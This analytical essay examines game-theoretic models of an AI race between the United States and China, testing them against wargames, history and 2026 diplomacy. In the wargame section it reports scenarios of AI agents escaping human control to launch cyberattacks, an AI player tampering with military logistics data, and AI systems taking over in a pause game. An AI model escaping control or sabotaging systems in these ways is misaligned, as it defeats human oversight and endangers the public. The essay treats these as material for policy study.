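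Chips that enforce the rules are not necessarily safer than chips that only report what they do. If the chips only report, cheating is possible but quickly visible, which keeps *w* near 50 percent. If the agreement fails, however, both sides can immediately put a large stock of unrestricted chips to forbidden uses. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that bypasses the restrictions can race while its rivals' chips remain restricted, so *w* could be much higher. A software flaw that unlocked every chip at once would be the worst case.

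A leader may also refuse to join an agreement. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent. Below that, the laggard could offer concessions. The laggard expects only 0.27 from a race, so it could give up 0.08 or more and still be far better off.

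Both of these calculations treat the time available for detection as fixed. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that it shrinks during a pause. The pause stops the development of more capable models, but the stock of chips keeps growing, so the later a state secretly resumes development, the faster it can reach the frozen frontier. In the paper, the leader starts six months ahead. A follower that broke the pause at the outset would need 12 months to catch up, because progress slows as less is left to copy from the leader. A follower that broke it two years later would need only 5.7 months.

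The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Both countries will pay for monitoring only up to what they gain from cooperating. In Gan's example the cost reaches that limit when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause:

| Terms of the pause | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| **Basic case** | 18.9 months |
| **Both sides also do verified safety research** | 25.5 months |
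| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 months |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | It can't start |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause for the United States and China, longer than any of these. Gan chose the numbers, including a six-month doubling time for computing power, to illustrate the mechanism. The conclusion that a pause becomes harder to sustain over time is more reliable than the dates. That conclusion also suggests that an agreement would last longer if it limited the growth of the chip stock as well as the training of new models.

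Inspectors can only warn of a violation, and the warning is useless if it comes after a rival has won a decisive advantage. Someone also has to act on it, so a 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, allows narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. This brings back the problems of deterrence by sabotage.

Accurate information can also provoke a sprint. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race only in its early stages. Near the end, monitoring would show the trailing state that it is about to lose, and that state might rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own. Inspection cannot remedy this, because the trailing state's fear of losing is justified.

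### Promises that are too expensive to break

The leader might instead reassure the laggard that defeat would be bearable. Patell and Guest call this a strategy of restraint: the United States would show that it wouldn't threaten the survival of other countries even if AI made this easy. They model it as a game with three steps:

1. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the laggard doesn't. The leader chooses how much to stake on a promise not to exploit a decisive advantage. The stake, *m*, could be its reputation or assets that it would forfeit.
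2. The laggard sees the stake and decides whether to start a preventive war, which gives each side a payoff of −*c*.
3. If there is no war, the leader gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

If the leader doesn't exploit its advantage, both sides get 0. If it does, it loses its stake and the laggard loses more than a war would have cost. An aggressive leader gains *V* from exploiting the advantage, while a restrained one gains nothing.

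Suppose *V* is 50 and *c* is 20. With a stake of 40, an aggressive leader makes the promise, waits until it has the advantage, then breaks its word and ends up with 10 points. With a stake of 50 or more, it gains nothing by breaking the promise, so both types of leader promise and keep their word, and the laggard has no reason to attack. In general, the stake *m* must be at least as large as *V* for the promise to hold. The laggard never learns which type it faces, so the promise works by changing payoffs, not by conveying information.

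A promise could tell the two types apart only if an aggressive leader refused to make it. In the basic game it never refuses, because refusing means war and a payoff of −20, while it can always promise, keep its word and get 0. Patell and Guest therefore add a cost *r*, which only an aggressive leader suffers if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the laggard will catch up. The promise then separates the types if

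*V* ≤ *m* − *c* and *c* ≤ *r*

With *r* at 30, an aggressive leader that has staked 60 still makes the promise and breaks it, because it loses 10 points that way and would lose 20 in a war. If the stake is above 70, it refuses to promise, since it would lose more than 20 points by breaking the promise and 30 by keeping it. The refusal shows the laggard that the leader is aggressive, but the laggard then ends up at war with every aggressive leader. If *r* were 10, the same stake would make an aggressive leader keep its promise and there would be no war. A laggard that mainly wants to survive therefore gains more from a stake that makes the leader keep its promise than from one that only reveals whether the leader is aggressive.

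A leader can't prove its restraint by spending money up front, because an aggressive leader would pay any sum that a restrained one would. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 points to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 70, because peace also lets it collect the 50 points from exploiting its advantage.

Real promises are weaker than this. A leader made rich by AI may care so little about losing its stake that *m* falls below *V* by the third step, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem.

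The type-shift problem is the risk that a restrained government gives way to an aggressive one. If this happens with probability *p*, and the laggard would lose *V*₂ if exploited, the laggard stays at peace only if *p* is no more than *c*/*V*₂. With *c* at 20 and *V*₂ at 100, the limit is 20 percent. If the laggard sees only a 50 percent chance that the leader will ever gain the advantage, the limit rises to 40 percent.

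This formula assumes that a government that turns aggressive will exploit its advantage. But a stake larger than *V* deters a new government just as it deterred the old one. The type-shift problem is therefore serious mainly when the stake is too small, or when a later government wants domination more than expected and *V* rises above *m*.

Patell and Guest look for stakes that would keep their value. The United States could house many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, agreeing that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Unlike money in escrow, the chips would never have to be returned, so an aggressive government could not simply wait to get them back before attacking. It might still try to recover them by force, but it would have to overpower the host and the victim at the same time.

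Domestic law could also discourage a government from breaking a promise if it gave Congress more say over the use of force, but the effect would depend on the drafting. One bill from 2014 covered operations by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, so it might not have covered a swift strike by autonomous weapons.

### Taking the option away

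Patell and Guest's more ambitious idea is the foreclosure guarantee, a step the leader takes now that makes it impossible to exploit an advantage later. Because the guarantee removes that option, its success doesn't depend on how much the leader would gain from exploiting the advantage.

One version of restraint applies to the AI systems themselves, which would be unable to design a weapon that could disarm a rival or would refuse to do so for anyone. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would have to verify the restriction in every known system and be satisfied that no secret system existed. A model that was harmless in itself might still help scientists invent something harmful or help build a successor without the restriction. Making the restriction permanent would be dangerous because it would also prevent people from correcting an AI system with the wrong goals.

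Another version is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. This would work only if most of the leader's arsenal consisted of such weapons and neither side could fool them about whether an attack was under way. A simpler restriction, such as a missile that disables itself over the rival's territory, would be easier to check, because the missile only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest also suggest systems that would automatically cut off the leader's military data centres if the leader struck first. They cite as a rough precedent the mechanism that restored UN sanctions on Iran unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

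In theory, a foreclosure guarantee is the only one of these arrangements that would survive a decisive advantage. But it lasts only until the leader can build a replacement without the restriction, which a state with superintelligence might do quickly. A partial guarantee could still give the laggard time to catch up. Patell and Guest regard these mechanisms as speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

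### Liability and a shared prize

Tan instead asks how to make winning less tempting. In the earlier example, the cost of deployment (*I*) is 1, the chance that AGI works (π) is one half, and each state's loss from a catastrophe (*D*) is 10. A state then deploys if AGI is worth more than 2, but deployment is worthwhile for the two states together only if AGI is worth more than 22.

One of Tan's remedies is private liability. A state that wants to deploy posts collateral, which it forfeits if its AGI fails. The rival posts nothing, so this loss doesn't cancel out when a state compares going first with following. To raise the deployment threshold to 22, the collateral must be 20, twice each state's loss from a catastrophe. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

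The other remedy is a larger share for the follower, for example through a windfall clause, an agreement to share the profits of AGI. The share that closes the gap is

*S*\* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)

In the example this is 5/11, or about 45 percent. The table shows what happens to the thresholds:

| Remedy | State prefers going first if AGI is worth more than | State expects to gain by deploying if AGI is worth more than |
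|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2 | 12 |
| **Follower gets 20%** | 3.3 | 15 |
| **Follower gets 40%** | 10 | 20 |
| **Follower gets 5/11** | 22 | 22 |
| **Liability of 10** | 12 | 22 |
| **Liability of 20** | 22 | 32 |

Sharing the prize can keep states from deploying at a loss, which liability can't do. At a share of 5/11, a state starts to prefer going first over following at a value of 22, which is also where going first breaks even. With a liability of 20, deployment happens at the right time for the two states together, but at values between 22 and 32 a state still goes first even though it expects to lose, because following would be even worse.

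The table also shows that giving the follower a small share of the prize has little effect. A share of one fifth raises the first threshold only from 2 to 3.3, and most of the increase comes as the share approaches one half. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100 instead of 10, the necessary share would rise from 45 percent to 49.5 percent. At exactly one half, no state would want to go first, however valuable AGI was, because its rival would get the same benefit without paying for the deployment. Tan considers some excess caution acceptable because states can recover from a delay but perhaps not from a catastrophe.

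Tan writes that a state forfeits its collateral if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong, but in the liability formula it loses the collateral only if the AGI fails. If the forfeit were certain, a collateral of 10 would be enough in the example. The difference matters because Tan concedes that no state could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Smaller sums still help, and the rule makes most sense for disasters after which someone is left to collect the collateral.

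A company answers to courts, but it is harder to say who would collect the collateral from a superpower, and a state that expected total dominance might be willing to lose it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a mechanism for AI companies that relies on the prospect of future business. A broker would arrange for companies to share computing power and data, charge a fee to cover the additional risk of catastrophe, and exclude any company that bypassed it. The threat of exclusion would have little effect on a state that no longer needed partners.

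Sharing the prize does not remove every reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces racing between AI companies to two causes: a faster company takes some of its rivals' chance of winning, and it imposes part of its risk on them. The second cause remains even if speed no longer affects who gets the prize. Tan's formula addresses this cause by making a state reluctant to go first. That works for two similar states, but the formula would be much harder to calibrate for several unequal ones.

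The more fundamental difficulty is Powell's commitment problem. The winner would owe 45 percent of its gains, but by then it would be too strong for anyone to force it to share them.

The leader could avoid this by sharing the technology as it develops, as the members of Young's consortium would do with their model weights. The laggard would then already hold its share, so it wouldn't need to trust a promise. In Gan's model, however, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Sharing the technology more evenly therefore leaves each side less time to respond if the other breaks the agreement.

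## How the models' assumptions compare with wargames, history and policy

Whether a shared prize or a system of inspections would work depends on how governments weigh winning against war and catastrophe, and nobody has measured that. Some evidence comes from how people behave in wargames, how often states have attacked a rival to stop it growing stronger, and what American, Chinese and British leaders said and did about AI in the autumn of 2026.

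### How players behave in wargames

Strategists have long used wargames to study nuclear war because, as an article in War on the Rocks notes, they have no nuclear wars between states to observe. The same is true of a race to AGI, which RAND has been studying through a series of exercises called Day After AGI. RAND held 52 sessions with nine scenarios in about a year, according to RAND's Rich Girven. The two-hour sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 players per session.

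The players usually act as the US president's senior national security advisers. They read reports about a crisis, discuss possible responses and recommend one, then repeat this after the crisis has developed. RAND chooses them for their careers and knowledge. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions about an AI-generated virus, in which 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts took part.

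The scenario closest to the models is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times for *Infinite Potential*. Players learn that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

Players often wanted to speed up American development through more investment and looser energy rules. Those who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

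This supports the basic comparison in Abraham and colleagues' game, in which a state races against a cautious rival if the advantage from racing, *T*, exceeds the shared loss, *c*. But it weakens the assumption that a state has a single *T* and a single *c*, because players with the same briefing disagreed about both. China would have to guess both what the American government wants and which of its members will win the argument.

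*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) also describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. It opens with a massive cyberattack that the government can't trace. About a week later in the game, investigators attribute it to AI agents that have escaped human control. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

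Most models of sabotage and retaliation assume that the victim knows who attacked it, which already looks doubtful in practice. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but the authorities had not yet identified them, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Suppose that retaliating gains a state 10 points if the rival was responsible and loses it 20 if not. The state should then retaliate only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival did it, but an attack by a rogue AI could look much like one by a rival.

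The main limit of these RAND sessions is that everyone plays an American. They can show how advisers reason about China, but not whether China would reciprocate restraint or carry out a threat.

### Games with a rival at the table

Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018, gives players rival roles running the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet and Baidu, all of which are trying to develop radically transformative AI. Over 43 games in about four years, players repeatedly reached international agreements and then had trouble making them last. This fits the idea that both sides can prefer a deal and still face a commitment problem. But the evidence comes from the facilitators' observations, and because the game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, its players may take a shared loss more seriously than a government would.

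Two tabletop games about the kind of pause that the AI Futures Project advocates had opposite results. When the United States was the cautious and competent state, it led an international pause and people kept control of AI. When China was the cautious and competent state, the AI systems won easily. Two games are weak evidence, but the difference fits the model by Roussel and colleagues. With a lead of 0.2, the total risk of catastrophe in that model falls from 15 percent to about 6 percent if only the leader pauses. If only the laggard pauses, the risk stays just below 15 percent, because the racing leader almost always wins.

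Newer exercises suggest that an agreement may come too late. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran games with senior German, Dutch and French officials, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. The players needed international cooperation to deal with AI models that crossed borders, but the negotiations were too slow for the crisis. The players also depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them. This weakens another assumption, made in many of the game-theoretic models, that a government at least knows how advanced its own country's AI is.

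*Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 2026 wargame in which members of Congress played against an AI agent playing China. The agent targeted the contractors who move supplies for the American military. When the American side tried to defend a wide range of systems, the agent switched to unprotected logistics software and tampered with the data that planners relied on. This supports the assumption in MAIM that sabotage is hard to defend against, though attacking supply software is much easier than permanently stopping an AI programme.

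An AI agent's choices are also poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used AI players for two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, and they argue that nobody yet knows why such players escalate. Human players' own habits and tolerance for risk influence their choices, and League and Dawson note that repeating a game removes only part of this influence. The 52 RAND sessions are therefore better evidence of the reasons people give than of how often a real government would choose a given course.

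### How often states have struck first

The reciprocal fear of surprise attack has rarely started a war. Dan Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, looked at wars between states since 1816 and found only three that were preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

Reiter thinks part of the reason is the political damage of attacking first. Israel struck first in 1967 and suffered politically for it, but in 1973 Prime Minister Golda Meir decided against a preemptive strike on the morning of the Egyptian and Syrian attack, partly for fear of losing American support. In the nuclear game, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will. If attacking first also lost it allies worth 2 points, that threshold would fall to 20 percent. Models that count only military losses therefore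 exaggerate how easily fear leads to war.

But Reiter's count leaves out crises that nearly led to such a war, and one of the three wars he counted killed millions of people. AI could also change the conditions under which leaders make these choices, for example by leaving a government minutes instead of days to decide.

Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer parallel to an attack on a rival's AI. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear programme of a state without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do either if they had already fought the target, if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged, or if the target was highly autocratic.

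Fear of a technology therefore depends heavily on who is about to get it, which supports models that include enmity. All three conditions would apply to an American government considering an attack on China, since the two countries fought in Korea. But the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, and China has them.

### A stronger state that held back

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also studied air strikes and covert sabotage. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than have the United States launch an unprovoked attack alone. China tested its first bomb a month later.

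A State Department study argued that a Chinese nuclear bomb wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that China could rebuild what an attack destroyed. This reasoning supports Powell's condition that a rational war requires a large, fast shift in power. It also shows that a government can expect a hostile rival to grow stronger and still prefer to wait.

The United States showed similar restraint when it had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. Some Americans proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, or before it could build many. President Truman did not attack, and NSC 68, a government strategy paper from 1950, rejected preventive war. The monopoly is one of the closest historical parallels to a state reaching AGI first, though American leaders had no reason to think that a few dozen atomic bombs would give them permanent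 control of the world.

States have carried out such attacks against weaker opponents. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. After the Osirak raid, Iraq started a much larger secret programme, whereas Syria never rebuilt its reactor. Iraq's response weakens the assumption that a successful attack restores the old balance, and gives some support to Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection that fighting may not solve the commitment problem.

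None of these targets had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, but did not. Nuclear weapons have not prevented every attack on states that have them, however. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when it probably already had nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Both attacks had limited aims, and a state that strikes a data centre might hope that its victim would see the strike as limited too.

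### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

Burdette and Demelash compared three AGI scenarios on several variables that affect the pressure for preventive attack. The later version of their RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state trying to keep its monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a rival's monopoly.

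This is a problem for models in which the desperate laggard is the main danger. In the earlier sabotage example, both sides have the same amount at stake. The laggard would fall from 50 points to 5 if it lost the race, and a leader with a monopoly would fall from 95 to 50 if the laggard caught up. A state should attack if its losses from the attack would be less than 45 points times the chance of success. If AGI gives the leader an 80 percent chance of success and the laggard has only a 50 percent chance, the leader would accept losses of up to 36 points and the laggard only 22.5. The leader would also know by then what AGI can do, whereas the laggard has to act on a forecast.

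Rendall and colleagues question whether an attack could eliminate a rival's programme at all. This weakens the assumption that the laggard's threat is credible, as do Mazarr's doubts about MAIM, policymakers' disbelief in superintelligence and the danger of nuclear war.

Leaders' disbelief may not last. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", and in November Burnham warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. The term "super intelligence" is by itself weak evidence of a change in belief, because Trump uses it for all AI, and a leader can use it without believing that AI would decide a war. But an argument for peace that depends on leaders not taking AI seriously weakens as they start to do so. Rendall and colleagues add that the same complacency could lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of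 AI.

A more durable reason for doubt is that AGI might not make its owner dominant. A report by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might sometimes be unable to. If a laggard is 80 percent sure that its rival will get AGI first, and gives the rival an even chance of turning it into a decisive advantage, it puts the overall chance of that outcome at 40 percent. In the bargaining example, this is too low for a laggard with four periods ahead of it to attack, since its threshold is 60 percent, but well above the 18 percent threshold for a laggard with ten periods ahead.

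The same report argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, but it doesn't rule out an attack. Stokes, its author, thinks that if China were about to reach AGI first, the US government should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres before the system was finished. A government can therefore think the worst case is unlikely and still prepare to act on it.

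### What Washington and Beijing agreed

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry announced the same two steps, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. The ministry also said the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

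In a fixed-prize race, neither side would want such a channel unless it expected to gain at the other's expense. Both sides wanted one, which supports the models with a shared loss. The channel might also help with the problem in Robot Insurgency, because a government that could ask its rival about a mysterious cyberattack would be a little less likely to retaliate against the wrong target, though the rival could lie.

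But after the summit Trump ruled out a pause, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports that he estimated the lead at at least a year, perhaps a year and a half. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added. Earlier that month he had posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

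These statements fit a prisoner's dilemma, or even a contest over a fixed prize, in which any slowdown helps the laggard. They don't fit the model by Roussel and colleagues very well, because in that model a state with a comfortable lead gives up less by being careful. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 1.4 times the value of winning. A leader that refuses must think that a catastrophe is less harmful or less likely than the model assumes, or that its lead is less secure. The last is plausible, since the research group Epoch AI has measured the American lead in months.

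The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the statement by President Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety, but notes that Washington tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The United States was therefore cooperating to prevent accidents while still trying to win the AI race.

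### Is China racing?

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The wording is from China's state news agency, Xinhua, as carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The statement fits a coordination game, but it also fits a race for a fixed prize, where a laggard would call for cooperation because anything that slows the leader helps it. As in Fearon's account of private information, a rival learns little from a statement that every type of government would make.

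China's behaviour is more informative. Rendall and colleagues see in it neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in the policies that follow from this story. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, since it earlier allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The tighter limits in November weaken this argument.

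If they are right, the usual assumption of two racing states is wrong for China, at least for now, but acting on it could make it true. With *T* at 20 and *c* at 30, the United States should pause only if it is at least two-thirds sure that China will. Suppose China is holding back, but Washington thinks this only 50 percent likely. The United States then races and gets 40 points instead of the 50 it would have had from a mutual pause. China now does better by racing too, and both end up with 20. Rendall and colleagues similarly expect that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted.

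### Britain's appeal for a common rule

On 30 November, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must serve the public and be kept from bad actors. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" along these lines when it leads the G20 in 2027.

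This is the language of a coordination game, in which states need a common rule to follow. The four guardrails contain no penalty for a state that breaks them. That is reasonable if every state prefers restraint once it trusts the others, but it would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the two superpowers, Britain has little chance of building superintelligence first, so it has little to gain from racing, and it has much to lose from a catastrophe. Two-player models leave out states like this, which can still affect what the main players know. Britain, for example, has offered to help other countries test AI models.

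A letter to Burnham from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also weakens assumptions about safety. The institute wrote that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Stafford and colleagues assume that states can eventually master the technology, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that everyone can see how far safety research has got. The institute was "highly uncertain" even about whether AI would outpace human control, so two governments with the same evidence could reach very different values of *c*. They may also not study the question equally closely, because the institute's American counterpart has about one-eighth of its annual budget.

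Timing is also a difficulty, because Burnham wants leaders to sign the compact in November 2027 but accepts that the world can't wait that long to act.

### When guardrails make a race safer

The measures that Washington and Beijing did agree on in 2026 reduce the danger of racing without reducing the reward for winning. In Abraham and colleagues' game they lower *c* and leave *T* at 20. Suppose that human control of weapons and better crisis communication cut *c* from 30 to 15. State 1's payoffs would change as follows:

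| | Both pause | Both race | Only State 1 races |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***c* = 30** | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| ***c* = 15** | 50 | 35 | 55 |

If both states will race anyway, the guardrails save each of them 15 points. But they turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that breaks a mutual pause now gets 55 points instead of 40. The United States was refusing to slow down in the autumn of 2026, so there was no pause to undermine and the guardrails were probably a clear gain. A later agreement to pause would need inspections or penalties to offset the extra 15 points a state would get by breaking it.
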